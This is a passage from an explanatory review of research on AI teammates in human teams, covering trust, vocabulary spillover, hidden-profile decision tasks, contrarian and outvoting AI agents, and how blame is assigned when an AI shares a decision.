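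The researchers studied the chat logs with Group Communication Analysis (GCA). As Choi, Samadi and colleagues explain in *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025), an earlier study from the same laboratory, GCA combines a computer model of meaning with the order of the messages to identify who responds to whose points. Suppose Ana writes that the storm will arrive by dusk, and Ben replies that dusk leaves four hours for the climb. Ben's reply raises his own score for responsivity and Ana's score for social impact. He could score just as well by disagreeing with her, because GCA measures whether people address each other's points, not whether they are friendly.

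| GCA measure | What it captures | The AI, compared with the students in its team | Students with an AI, compared with students in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much a member contributes | Highest in all 16 teams | Lower |
| Internal cohesion | How closely a member's messages follow their own earlier ones | Highest or joint highest in 14 of 16 teams | No significant difference |
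| Responsivity | How far a member takes up what others said | No significant difference | Lower: 0.065 against 0.098 |
| Social impact | How far others take up what the member said | No significant difference | Lower: 0.068 against 0.099 |
| Newness | How much new information a member adds | Lower | No significant difference |
| Communication density | How much meaning a member packs into each message | Lower | No significant difference |

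Students who worked with an AI scored about a third lower on responsivity and social impact than students in all-human teams, though their messages were no less informative. They did not ignore the AI, whose points had about as much impact as their own. Their lower participation score is weaker evidence than it seems, because GCA normally scores participation relative to an equal share of the conversation. When an AI takes more than its share, the students must on average fall below theirs.

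In questionnaires, students in teams with an AI reported less belonging (feeling valued, accepted and connected) than students in all-human teams, averaging 4.58 against 5.27. This difference is right at the threshold for significance, which is stricter when many measures are tested because some differences will turn up by chance. Students with an AI also reported lower status, a weaker sense that members shared voice and influence equally, and this difference was clearly significant. But the AI talked the most in every team it joined, so the students may have been describing the conversation accurately.

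In the 16 teams that had an AI, students felt less valued the more of the conversation the AI took up (correlation −0.52). With so few teams, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the true link could be strong or almost absent. It is also unclear which causes which, since students who feel out of place may write little, leaving the AI with a larger share. Graffius (2026) points out in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked, which would be needed to settle the question.

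Nixon and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the two kinds of team changed around when the students learned of the climber's recklessness. Four tests found no change, and the researchers conclude that the gap is "immediate rather than emergent". Four null results from 33 teams are weak evidence for that conclusion, and a slow change could take longer than 18 minutes to show.

Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because teams with an AI had two students and the other teams had three. Students in the AI teams had only one other student to respond to, and pairs may talk differently from trios whether or not an AI is present.

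The AI was also a narrow test case. Graffius notes that it was a small model with one fixed persona and a limit of 50 tokens per message, very roughly 40 words. A quieter or more capable AI might have left the students more room to contribute. Persona may matter as well. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment with 905 people, examines how AI personas affect psychological safety. Graffius adds that the student teams with an AI included only three men, and that the student study had no strong measure of whether the teams decided well.

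The earlier study by Choi and colleagues is the best check on these results, and it did not find the same loss. It compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and an AI, this time OpenAI's GPT-4. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by their value for surviving on the moon or in a freezing wilderness. The AI again talked a lot and repeated itself. Yet students with an AI averaged 0.092 on responsivity, higher than the 0.08 for students in all-human teams, though the difference was not significant. Social impact did not differ significantly either.

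That result comes from more than twice as many teams, which makes a general claim about AI teammates hard to support. It is also some evidence against group size as the explanation for the later finding, because Choi and colleagues also compared two students with three and saw no drop. The task may explain the difference. Students in the earlier study came to treat the AI as a "secretary" and asked it to keep the list in order, which may have left them free to talk to each other. A list of survival items is easier to divide up this way than a judgement about what rescuers owe to a reckless climber.

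In the earlier study, students with an AI also used more social language than students without one. One conversation suggests that an awkward AI can give people something to share. A student praised the team's work with the slang word "fire", and the AI replied that fire cannot burn on the moon. The student explained the expression, and the other student typed a long laugh.

Other comparisons mostly favour all-human teams. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI pilot spoke less often and more briefly than all-human crews, and the AI spoke more than the people did. When the task became harder, all-human crews talked slightly more, while teams with an AI talked less. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, all-human teams reported learning more from one another and giving everyone's ideas more consideration. Such differences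 may arise partly because replacing a person with an AI leaves fewer people to talk to.

Almost none of this evidence covers more than one session, but *Out of sync* (2026) followed 17 student teams with an AI teammate for five weeks. The students' views of their team's collaboration improved even though they rated the agent poorly. The AI may not have contributed to this improvement, since teams often work better together as members get to know each other.

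### Words and topics that spread from the AI

An AI can influence a conversation between people even after it has left. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) call this spillover and test for it in two randomised experiments.

In one study, 97 people used ChatGPT to help answer five customer complaints. For some participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to suggest warm, empathetic replies, and for others, formal replies based on company guidelines. An experimenter who did not know which version each participant had used then interviewed them face to face for about five minutes about how a customer service team should handle complaints.

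People who have just discussed a faulty film stream will naturally say "movie" and "buffer", so counting repeated words would exaggerate the chatbot's influence. Riedl and colleagues therefore compared each participant's utterances with two sets of words, one from the participant's own session with the chatbot and one from the session of someone who had used the other version. Utterances shared an average of 3.00 words with the participant's own session and 2.79 with the other person's (*p* = 0.0185). The difference is only about a fifth of a word per utterance, but because the researchers assigned the chatbot's style at random, it is good evidence that the style carried over. The study doesn't show whether this does any harm, because the listener was an experimenter rather than a colleague and nobody measured whether the two got on worse.

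The other experiment used real groups. Riedl and colleagues studied 69 people in 20 teams of three or four. Each team spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. At fixed intervals, an assistant called the "Puzzle Master" played a recorded message. Its hints were useful for half the teams and misleading or irrelevant for the others. Within each half, some teams heard a human-sounding voice and others a robotic one.

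The teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned and adopted some of its vocabulary. After it named a central object in the puzzle, the share of mentions that used its term rose by about six percentage points, and by 15 points among teams that heard useful hints in a human-sounding voice. Teams with an unhelpful assistant adopted its terms for minor objects but not for the central ones. The assistant could direct a group's attention even though most participants (77%) did not regard it as a member of the team and participants generally did not trust it.

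Riedl and colleagues also counted pronouns, because close-knit groups are thought to say "we" more often. Teams with an unhelpful assistant rarely said "we" if its voice sounded human, but showed strong signs of cohesion if it sounded robotic. The researchers suggest that people united against the useless robot because it was easy to treat as an outsider, while an assistant with a human-sounding voice was harder to exclude. The students laughing about "fire" on the moon would fit this explanation. But there were only five teams in each condition, so one or two talkative teams could shift the pronoun count considerably. Pronouns are also only an indirect sign of cohesion, which is not the same as trust.

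Every team in the puzzle experiment had an assistant, so the results compare kinds of assistant and cannot show that teams would have been closer without one. The assistant only played recordings and could not respond to anyone. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects, though they think the output of generative AI is much harder to review in advance. A shared vocabulary and a common focus ordinarily help a team, but when the AI is wrong, it can draw everyone's attention to the same unhelpful place at once.

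### Lower trust in pairs but not in threes

Two experiments in *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) seem to suggest that trust suffers in a small team and recovers in a larger one. Hedrih (2024) describes the set-up in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*. Participants imagined they worked for a smartphone company and had to persuade its chief executive to finance a fitness app. In the first experiment, with 494 participants, a designer worked with a software developer. The researchers told some designers that the developer was an AI, but the developer was always another participant, trained to communicate like an AI. The second experiment, with 318 participants, added a marketing expert to each team.

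In the two-member teams, people found an "AI" teammate less trustworthy than a human one, so they trusted it less. In exploratory analyses, Georganta and Ulfert also found that people with an "AI" teammate identified less with the team. In the three-member teams, trust was similar with or without an "AI" member. Performance did not differ in either experiment.

The lower trust in the two-member teams was trust in the supposed AI, so it is not evidence about trust between people. Only the three-member teams had two people working alongside an "AI", and the researchers found no loss of trust in those teams. A third member may help because two people can make sense of the AI together, but the experiments do not establish this. They were run separately with different participants. The second had about 106 teams, compared with 247 in the first, so a difference of the same size was harder to detect.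 The experiments also tested reactions to a label and a manner of speaking, because a person played the AI, and a trained student taking normal turns would not flood a chat as Clever Lamarr did.

*When AI joins a team*, from the German research centre RC Trust, describes an experiment in which pairs brainstormed together before researchers added either another person or an AI. Teams that gained an AI reported less cohesion and identified less with the team. Participants also identified less with the AI than with their human teammates, which makes the team-level result ambiguous. Someone who feels close to one teammate and distant from the other will give the team a middling rating, even if the tie between the two people is as strong as before. Other experiments had mixed results. Trust fell in teams playing Super Mario after an AI replaced a player, but employees at Procter & Gamble reported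 more positive emotions when they worked with AI.

Misunderstandings could also damage trust, especially if an AI expresses itself vaguely and people do not notice. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 126 people each planned and wrote an astronomy column with either the AI model DeepSeek, working partly from a script, or a person the researchers had trained. At set points, this partner left out something important or said something ambiguous, such as "This option still needs consideration".

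Working with an AI did not in itself significantly lower trust. Ambiguous messages lowered trust more than omissions did, and the difference was slightly larger when the partner was an AI (*p* = 0.044). The corresponding result for the quality of the finished work was not significant (*p* = 0.079). The paper's abstract, however, attributes lower trust specifically to omissions by the AI.

A more serious problem is that, according to the method section, every participant met both kinds of misunderstanding and answered the questionnaire only once, at the end, so the trust score cannot show which kind lowered trust. The experiment also paired each person with only one partner, so it did not test what happens between two colleagues when the AI they share is unclear. They might clear up the confusion together, or they might act on different interpretations and blame each other for the result.

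### Questions that no longer reach a colleague

Many workers say they now ask an AI things they would once have asked a colleague. The blog post *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* cites a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which half of employees said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports a survey of over 22,000 employees by MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests. It found that 74% of regular AI users ask a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague. It also found that 59% of workers ask colleagues for second opinions less often than before, and 46% know less about how their colleagues think.

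Small requests of this kind may be how colleagues learn whom they can rely on, as Smashing Magazine's *The “Bug-Free” Workforce* (2026) argues. It attributes much of a team's psychological safety to frequent, low-stakes exchanges such as quick questions and hallway conversations. If so, a team could lose trust even without a quarrel, because its members have fewer occasions to help each other.

*Team Dynamics Weaken When Employees Turn to AI Instead of Colleagues* (Niederhoffer, Rapuano and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, October 2026) reports a survey of more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries. The more people turned to AI in place of a teammate, the worse their trust and coordination seemed to be. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) puts the drop in both at 20% or more.

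The survey shows a correlation between asking an AI and lower trust in colleagues, since nobody assigned the workers to ask one or the other. The word "drop" suggests more than this, namely that trust was high and fell after AI arrived. People who already distrust their colleagues have good reason to take their questions elsewhere, and in that case the lack of trust came first. General discontent may also affect all of a worker's answers, a weakness this survey shares with the questionnaires on Lencioni's model.

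Working conditions can produce the same pattern even if AI has no effect on trust at all. Take 100 office workers who rate their trust in colleagues at 80 out of 100, and 100 remote workers who rate it at 60 because they seldom meet anyone. Suppose 30 of the office workers and 70 of the remote workers regularly ask an AI instead of a colleague. The average trust of those who ask the AI is then

$$\frac{30 \times 80 + 70 \times 60}{100} = 66$$

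and the average of the others is

$$\frac{70 \times 80 + 30 \times 60}{100} = 74$$

In this example, the AI users report 11% less trust, even though nobody's trust changed when they started using AI. Researchers can control for remote work by comparing remote workers only with each other, but they would also have to control for overwork, staff turnover, poor management and anything else that makes colleagues both harder to trust and harder to reach. MyIQ concedes in the report on its much larger survey that the findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships".

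Low trust in colleagues could also be both a cause and an effect of using AI. An employee who finds a colleague unhelpful asks the AI instead, and then has fewer chances to notice if the colleague becomes more helpful. An employer could test whether AI use lowers trust by giving an AI assistant to randomly chosen teams first, and asking everyone how much they trust named colleagues before and after those teams get it. If trust fell further in those teams than in the others, remote work or an existing dislike of colleagues would be unlikely to explain the difference.

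## Unspoken disagreement and weak commitment

A team can agree on a poor choice because nobody mentions the facts that count against it. Open disagreement helps because people have to give reasons, which often include something the others did not know. In Lencioni's model, silence in the meeting also weakens commitment afterwards.

### How three sensible people choose the wrong candidate

Psychologists study this failure with the hidden-profile task, which goes back to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. The experimenter gives each member of a group a different set of facts about several options, and each set favours a worse option. The group can tell which option is best only by pooling its facts.

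Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah must hire one of two candidates, North or South. South has two strengths, and all three colleagues know both. North has three strengths, but each colleague knows a different one.

| | Known strengths of South | Known strengths of North | Better candidate on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | S1, S2 | N1 | South, 2–1 |
| Eli | S1, S2 | N2 | South, 2–1 |
| Farah | S1, S2 | N3 | South, 2–1 |
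| All three together | S1, S2 | N1, N2, N3 | North, 3–2 |

If they begin with a vote, South wins 3–0. All three people are counting the same two facts, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence for South than it looks. One contribution will not change the outcome. If Dana mentions N1, Eli and Farah see a tie, while Dana still prefers South. If Eli then mentions N2, Farah sees North ahead, but Dana and Eli see a tie. All three see North ahead only after each of them has spoken.

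Chance alone makes that unlikely. Say each person mentions each fact they know with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{a shared fact comes up}) = 1-(1-p)^3, \qquad P(\text{a private fact comes up}) = p$$

With *p* = 0.4, a shared fact comes up in 78% of discussions and a given private fact in 40%. All three of North's strengths come up in only 0.4³, or about 6%. Even if everyone talks much more and *p* rises to 0.7, all three come up in only 34%.

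Real groups also have habits that make matters worse. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, describe three from an established model of group decisions. Members bargain over the preferences they arrived with instead of exchanging facts, mention and repeat shared facts more than private ones, and give more weight to facts that somebody else can confirm. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, add that people tend to share facts that support the option they already like, and that some are too anxious to voice dissent.

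### An AI with all the facts or only some of them

Zercher and colleagues tested whether an AI can help with this task. They asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the facts that everyone received included all of Gamma's bad attributes and only one of the good ones. Participants had ten minutes to memorise their facts and up to 30 minutes to discuss them face to face.

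Some teams also had "Alex", a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, open on a laptop. In one condition, Alex had all the facts. In another, it worked with two people instead of three and had only the facts that the third person would have had. The researchers told participants that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| Team | Number of teams | Chose Gamma | Private facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
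| Three people | 25 | 28% | 39% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 28 | 68% | 79% |
| Two people and an AI with some of the facts | 28 | 29% | 58% |

The all-human teams did hardly better than guessing, which would give 25%, and 92% of them chose a candidate who already had clear support before the discussion. The fully informed AI changed this by recommending Gamma, whom few members favoured, and many teams then chose a candidate with very little prior support. These teams clearly did better than the all-human teams (augmentation), but not better than the AI would have done alone (synergy). The researchers had adjusted the AI until it reliably recommended Gamma, so it would have been right almost every time, whereas about a third of the teams it advised chose someone else.

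Teams whose AI held only some of the facts gained no accuracy, even though they discussed the AI's private facts about three times as much per person as all-human teams did. They also questioned the AI more often than teams with a fully informed AI did, and only 41% followed its recommendation.

The teams were right to reject that recommendation, because the AI had incomplete facts and recommended a wrong candidate, just as Dana, Eli and Farah each would. They needed to use the AI's facts and ignore its conclusion, but most returned to their earlier opinions. All eight teams in this condition that chose Gamma had a member who favoured Gamma from the start, as did six of the seven successful all-human teams. Without a fully informed AI, a team almost never chose the right candidate unless a member already disagreed with the popular choice.

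Zercher and colleagues attribute the difference to whether team members can confirm what the AI tells them. When the AI has all the facts, at least one member has already read each of them. Members recognise their own facts in its answers, come to trust it and use the other facts it gives them. When the AI has facts that no member has read, nobody can confirm them. The team is surprised, questions the AI, trusts it less and returns to its original preferences.

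The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Zercher and colleagues based it on recordings of the same teams, and they measured trust only after the discussion, when each team had already accepted or rejected the AI's advice. The difference in trust was modest (3.47 versus 3.21 on a five-point scale). A simpler explanation is that one AI recommended the right candidate and the other a wrong one. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using an AI that lists its private facts but recommends no candidate.

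### More facts without better decisions

Few workplaces have an AI with access to everything each member knows. Two other experiments used an AI that had no information about the options and only managed the discussion.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose between three job candidates. Some groups had an AI facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. Alsobay and colleagues asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. Their AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the groups' decisions.

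Differences between the tasks may explain some of the contrast. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that pooled its facts only had to count those ratings. The groups choosing a city had to decide for themselves how to weigh high humidity against friendly residents. These groups also had more people to draw facts from, and the arithmetic of the hiring example shows that a group can share much more and still miss the few facts that would change its decision.

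Some of the improvement reported by Córdova and colleagues may come from a lone dissenter joining a majority that was already right. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with an AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, whether right or wrong. The results on information sharing are consistent with this explanation. An AI that wrote to the whole group raised the number of private facts shared about the best candidate from 1.7 to 2.3. An AI that wrote to each member privately raised it only to 1.9, which was not a significant change, yet the two kinds of group were equally accurate.

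### AI teammates instructed to disagree

An AI can supply dissent when a team lacks it. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* tested this with 905 people in 572 three-member teams, some of which included one or two AI agents with ordinary names such as Kevin. Supportive agents encouraged people and looked for consensus, while contrarian agents questioned assumptions and challenged whatever the team was about to agree on. The researchers did not mention that any teammate might be an AI, and few participants could tell. Participants identified 31% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human teammates.

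Each team discussed one task for ten minutes. The analytical task was to rank items by their usefulness after a crash in a frozen wilderness, the creative task was to invent a film plot, and the ethical task was to decide whom a self-driving car should protect. Participants did the task alone before and after the discussion, so the experiment measured how much each person improved rather than the quality of a joint team decision.

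The table shows how teams of two people and one AI differed from all-human teams, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | No significant difference | −0.67 |
| Quality of the discussion, as rated by researchers | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| Satisfaction with teamwork | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Individual improvement, analytical task | No significant difference | +0.85 |
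| Individual improvement, creative and ethical tasks | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The paper presents the effects on safety and discussion quality as general, but their exact sizes may apply to only one task. The statistical model allows the effects to differ by task, and the reported degrees of freedom fit the number of teams that did a single task better than the number that did all three.

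People who work with a contrarian AI can thus give better individual answers even when they feel less safe in the team. But the gain appeared only where experts had a definite solution, and disagreement may not have caused it. People who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more on the analytical task than people in all-human teams. The wilderness exercise is well-known and decades old, so the expert solution may have been in the language model's training data, and the model may have passed some of it on whether it was supportive or contrarian.

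Besides disagreeing, the contrarian agents expressed more negative emotion, moralised more and used less positive language than the human participants. The scarcity of positive language explained part of the drop in discussion quality, but the agents' wording explained little of the drop in safety. An AI that disagreed more pleasantly might do less social damage. The experiment lasted only ten minutes, which was too short to show whether people who felt unsafe would withhold later objections.

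People can dismiss dissent more easily when they know an AI is voicing it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes groups in which junior members disagreed with their seniors. In one version, juniors could send their objections privately to an AI, which reworded them, combined them with its own arguments and posted them to the group. This was meant to protect the juniors, but their average rating of psychological safety was 3.17, compared with 4.25 without an AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Some juniors had expected the AI to give their opinion more weight and felt intimidated when the group ignored it.

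The same research also tested an AI that posted only its own counterarguments. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a companion paper, reports that dissenting members felt less marginalised and more satisfied, with no loss of psychological safety. The AI made disagreement seem normal, and the juniors did not have to watch the group ignore their own words. This suggests that an AI can disagree without making people feel unsafe, at least when it sides with a human dissenter rather than opposing the whole group.

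### Outvoted by two AIs

In the studies so far, people could ignore the AI. *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed that option by giving AI agents a vote. Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025) reports that 175 engineering students each designed a bridge structure over 30 trials with two AI teammates, Alex and Taylor. In every trial, each of the three proposed a change to the design, and then all three voted independently on the proposals. The majority choice was adopted, and the student saw whether it had made the bridge better or worse.

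Students outvoted by their AI teammates could only watch the team carry out the other plan. Hu and colleagues found no strong negative emotions among them when that plan turned out well. Psychology Today reports that people are generally neutral about being outvoted by AI, but the researchers' summary limits the finding to good outcomes. People may mind much more when the AI teammates overrule them and are wrong.

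Students' self-confidence did not consistently match whether the team's choice had been better or worse than their own proposal. According to Psychology Today, self-confidence rose when poorly performing AIs outvoted a student, which the article describes as a dangerous blind spot. Some of that rise could be reasonable, since the failure of a bad plan suggests that the student's own plan deserved more support. It becomes a problem if students treat their teammates' poor designs as evidence that they are good designers themselves.

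Chong's chess study in *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* found the opposite effect, with poor AI performance lowering people's confidence in themselves. The players decided whether to accept the AI's suggestions, so they were partly responsible for every bad move they accepted, whereas a student who voted against a bad design had no such reason for self-doubt.

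One AI that was often wrong was enough to make the team's results significantly worse. A simplified case shows why a second, better AI does not make up for it. Suppose the team votes on yes-or-no questions, the three members err independently, the person and one AI are each right with probability *q*, and the weaker AI is right with probability *w*. The majority is right if the two good members are both right, or if one of them is right and the weaker AI sides with that one:

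$$P(\text{majority right}) = q^2 + 2q(1-q)w$$

With *q* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.8, the team is right 90% of the time. If *w* drops to 0.4, the team is right only 77% of the time, and the person would do better alone. The vote beats a single good member only if *w* is above one half, however large *q* is. The bridge task was more complicated, with three proposals to choose from. The calculation also assumes that members vote independently, which is doubtful when both AIs run on the same model. If the two AIs always vote alike, they outvote the person on every disagreement, so the person's vote never changes the result.

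### Commitment to the team and its decisions

The bridge experiment cannot test Lencioni's idea that people accept a decision they argued against if colleagues heard them out, because the students made proposals and voted but did not debate, and they had no human colleague to hear them.

Researchers have come closer to measuring commitment by asking people how they feel about their teammates. *AI Agents as Team Members* (Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva, 2023) reports an early laboratory experiment that varied whether one member of a team was a human or an AI, whether that member performed well, and whether the rest of the team did. Participants thought the AI was more able and more honest than a human member but less concerned for others' interests. These differences offset each other, and people were as willing to work with the AI as with a human.

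They were nevertheless less satisfied with how the team had worked. They also perceived less conflict when a well-performing member was an AI than when an equally good member was human. The AI lost that advantage when it performed poorly, but people did not judge it more harshly than a human. It is hard to say whether less perceived conflict is good. Members may have had less to argue about, or they may have stopped arguing with a teammate who was usually right, which would leave the team unprotected when that teammate was wrong.

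Willingness to work with an AI also differs from commitment to the team, since someone may be happy to keep a useful program but care little about the group that uses it. Identification with the team is a closer measure of commitment. Two of the experiments on trust between teammates found that people identified less with their team when a teammate was, or was said to be, an AI. This may be partly because of how they saw the AI itself. The pilot-selection teams, for example, regarded Alex more as a tool than as a teammate, even though the researchers had introduced it as part of the team.

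The evidence is thinnest on commitment to a decision. None of these experiments followed a team after its choice to see whether members who had doubts carried out their part. The pilot never flew, and the student teams had no further work to do together. A dissatisfied employee, however, can approve a plan and then quietly neglect it for weeks.

Votes are poor evidence of whether team members privately agree. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, people sent about 60% more messages agreeing to a choice when an AI managed the discussion, and they voted unanimously more often. But they knew they would earn a bonus only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a member who still had doubts had a financial reason to go along with the others.

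## Avoided accountability for joint decisions

When a team's decision turns out badly, somebody has to answer for it. Lencioni thought teams avoid this because colleagues find it awkward to confront one another. When an AI shares in the decision, people can also avoid accountability by saying that the AI got it wrong.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank where a loan officer and an AI process loan applications together. An audit finds they have been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer insists she followed the workflow. The vendor argues that its model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit cannot find any single step that caused the harm.

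"Who is responsible?" could mean whether the loan officer feels responsible, whether other people blame her, or whether she is accountable, which means that she has to justify the rejections to someone. She might feel responsible although nobody blames her, or she might lose her job without ever having been asked to explain a rejection, in which case the blame comes too late to improve her decisions. In most experiments, people rate responsibility or divide it up, which measures feelings or blame, and very few experiments require anyone to justify a decision.

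### How responsibility spreads to an AI

Diffusion of responsibility originally described groups of people. The larger the group, the more its members distance themselves from their own part in the result. An AI could have the same effect, because a reviewer only has to believe that some of the deciding or checking has already happened.

This does harm if it makes people check less. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches an error with probability 0.8. Her employer adds a second reviewer, and each of them now checks less carefully because the other is there. If each catches the error with probability *c*, independently of the other, then

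$$P(\text{someone catches it}) = 1-(1-c)^2$$

With *c* = 0.5, two reviewers together catch 0.75 of errors, less than the 0.8 that one caught alone. They do better than one only if *c* stays above about 0.55. An AI reviewer does not become less careful because a person is also checking, so only the person might. If the AI catches half of all errors, the person's catch rate can fall from 0.8 to 0.6 before the pair does worse than the person did alone.

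*Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* (Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether people hand responsibility to software. In the study, 102 people, most of them students with part-time jobs, read car reviews and judged whether each one recommended buying the car. A chatbot called "ConsultantBot" also gave verdicts, which came from a person who had read the reviews beforehand and was sometimes wrong. Afterwards, participants rated who was responsible on a five-point scale, from fully themselves to fully the assistant. Stieglitz and colleagues concluded that people tended to hand responsibility to the assistant.

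Every participant had the assistant, so the experiment cannot show that people would have felt more responsible without one. On the scale, giving the assistant more responsibility also meant giving the person less, although in real life both can be fully to blame. The researchers also chose a task on which people relied on the assistant. They had tried a brainstorming task too, in a ten-person pilot, but four people never consulted the assistant during it. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because ConsultantBot chose prewritten answers by keyword and judging the reviews correctly or incorrectly had no consequences.

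In a later study, *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks had seven groups of four people brainstorm with a chatbot based on a large language model. Their qualitative findings suggest that the AI's effect on the diffusion of responsibility depends on how people see and use the AI. Seven groups are too few to establish which ways of using it are risky.

Any claim that people feel "less responsible" when working with an AI needs a comparison. Someone working with an AI might feel less responsible than they would alone, but more responsible than they would with a human colleague. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from using different comparisons.

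### When the nearest human takes the blame

Too much responsibility can also fall on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

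One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to do so with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but Elish objects that "pilot error" leaves out how automation had reduced their practice at manual flying and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

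A person is in a moral crumple zone when they get much of the blame but had little real control. A radiologist who ignores an obvious tumour because the software missed it may deserve the blame. A clerk with 20 seconds to approve each of the AI's decisions probably does not, even if the company's records list the clerk as the decision-maker.

In four studies, Nyilasy and colleagues asked people to read about a mistake by a two-member team that handled bank loans. One employee's teammate was an AI in some versions and a person in others, and the story gave no reason to think either member had caused the mistake. Some participants imagined being the employee and rated their own responsibility, while others rated someone else's responsibility in that role. The table shows average ratings on a 100-point scale, with the difference in standard deviations (*d*).

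| Study and number of people | Whose responsibility | Mistake | AI teammate | Human teammate | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | One's own | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 across both rows) | Another employee's | High-harm mistake in lending | 65.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 (different participants) | Another employee's | Filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296) | One's own | Irresponsible lending | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
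| 4 (601 across both rows) | Another employee's | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 (different participants) | One's own | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person. They did so even when rating themselves, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame for a failure. They still showed that tendency in the fourth study, where they gave themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than others gave an employee in the same position, whether the teammate was an AI or a person. Having an AI teammate raised both ratings by 9 or 10 points.

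Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy, or how freely a party seems able to choose its actions. People blame an employee less for following orders than for acting independently. They may similarly see an AI as working within instructions and guardrails, so the human seems like the one who could have questioned or overruled it. Ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for the effect in the second study. Beliefs about whether the AI has a mind did not, nor did feeling that the AI threatened one's self-worth.

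If participants blamed the human more because they thought the human had more control, the extra blame should shrink as AI agents come to act more independently. That blame may also be fair, so these studies are only partial evidence for a moral crumple zone. To find out whether blame exceeds control, researchers would have to vary how much the employee could see and change, and test whether the blame falls when the employee can do almost nothing.

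Accepting responsibility in an imagined bank also has no consequences, while a real loan officer facing dismissal has a strong incentive to blame the software. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, and all four used bank lending, so the effect may be weaker in other settings.

Their result is still compatible with diffusion of responsibility, because they compared working with an AI teammate to working with a human one, but not to working alone. If an employee who takes 48 points of responsibility with an AI and 41 with a human colleague would take 90 alone (an invented figure), then the AI diffuses responsibility, but less than the colleague does.

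### Calling the AI an employee

Companies have begun to give AI agents names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* describes a conceptual paper from November 2026 which argues that what an AI does, how people experience it and who should answer for it are separate questions. A company can formally decide who is responsible while the AI's name and manner lead staff to place responsibility elsewhere.

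Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, ran the best-known experiment on this problem and describe it in a March 2026 draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They define an "AI employee" as an AI agent with a formal role in the organisation, such as a fixed set of tasks, access to data or some authority to act. Their invented example, "Heath Ledger", matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts approval memos, but cannot release a payment until a human manager signs off.

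Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the respondents took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

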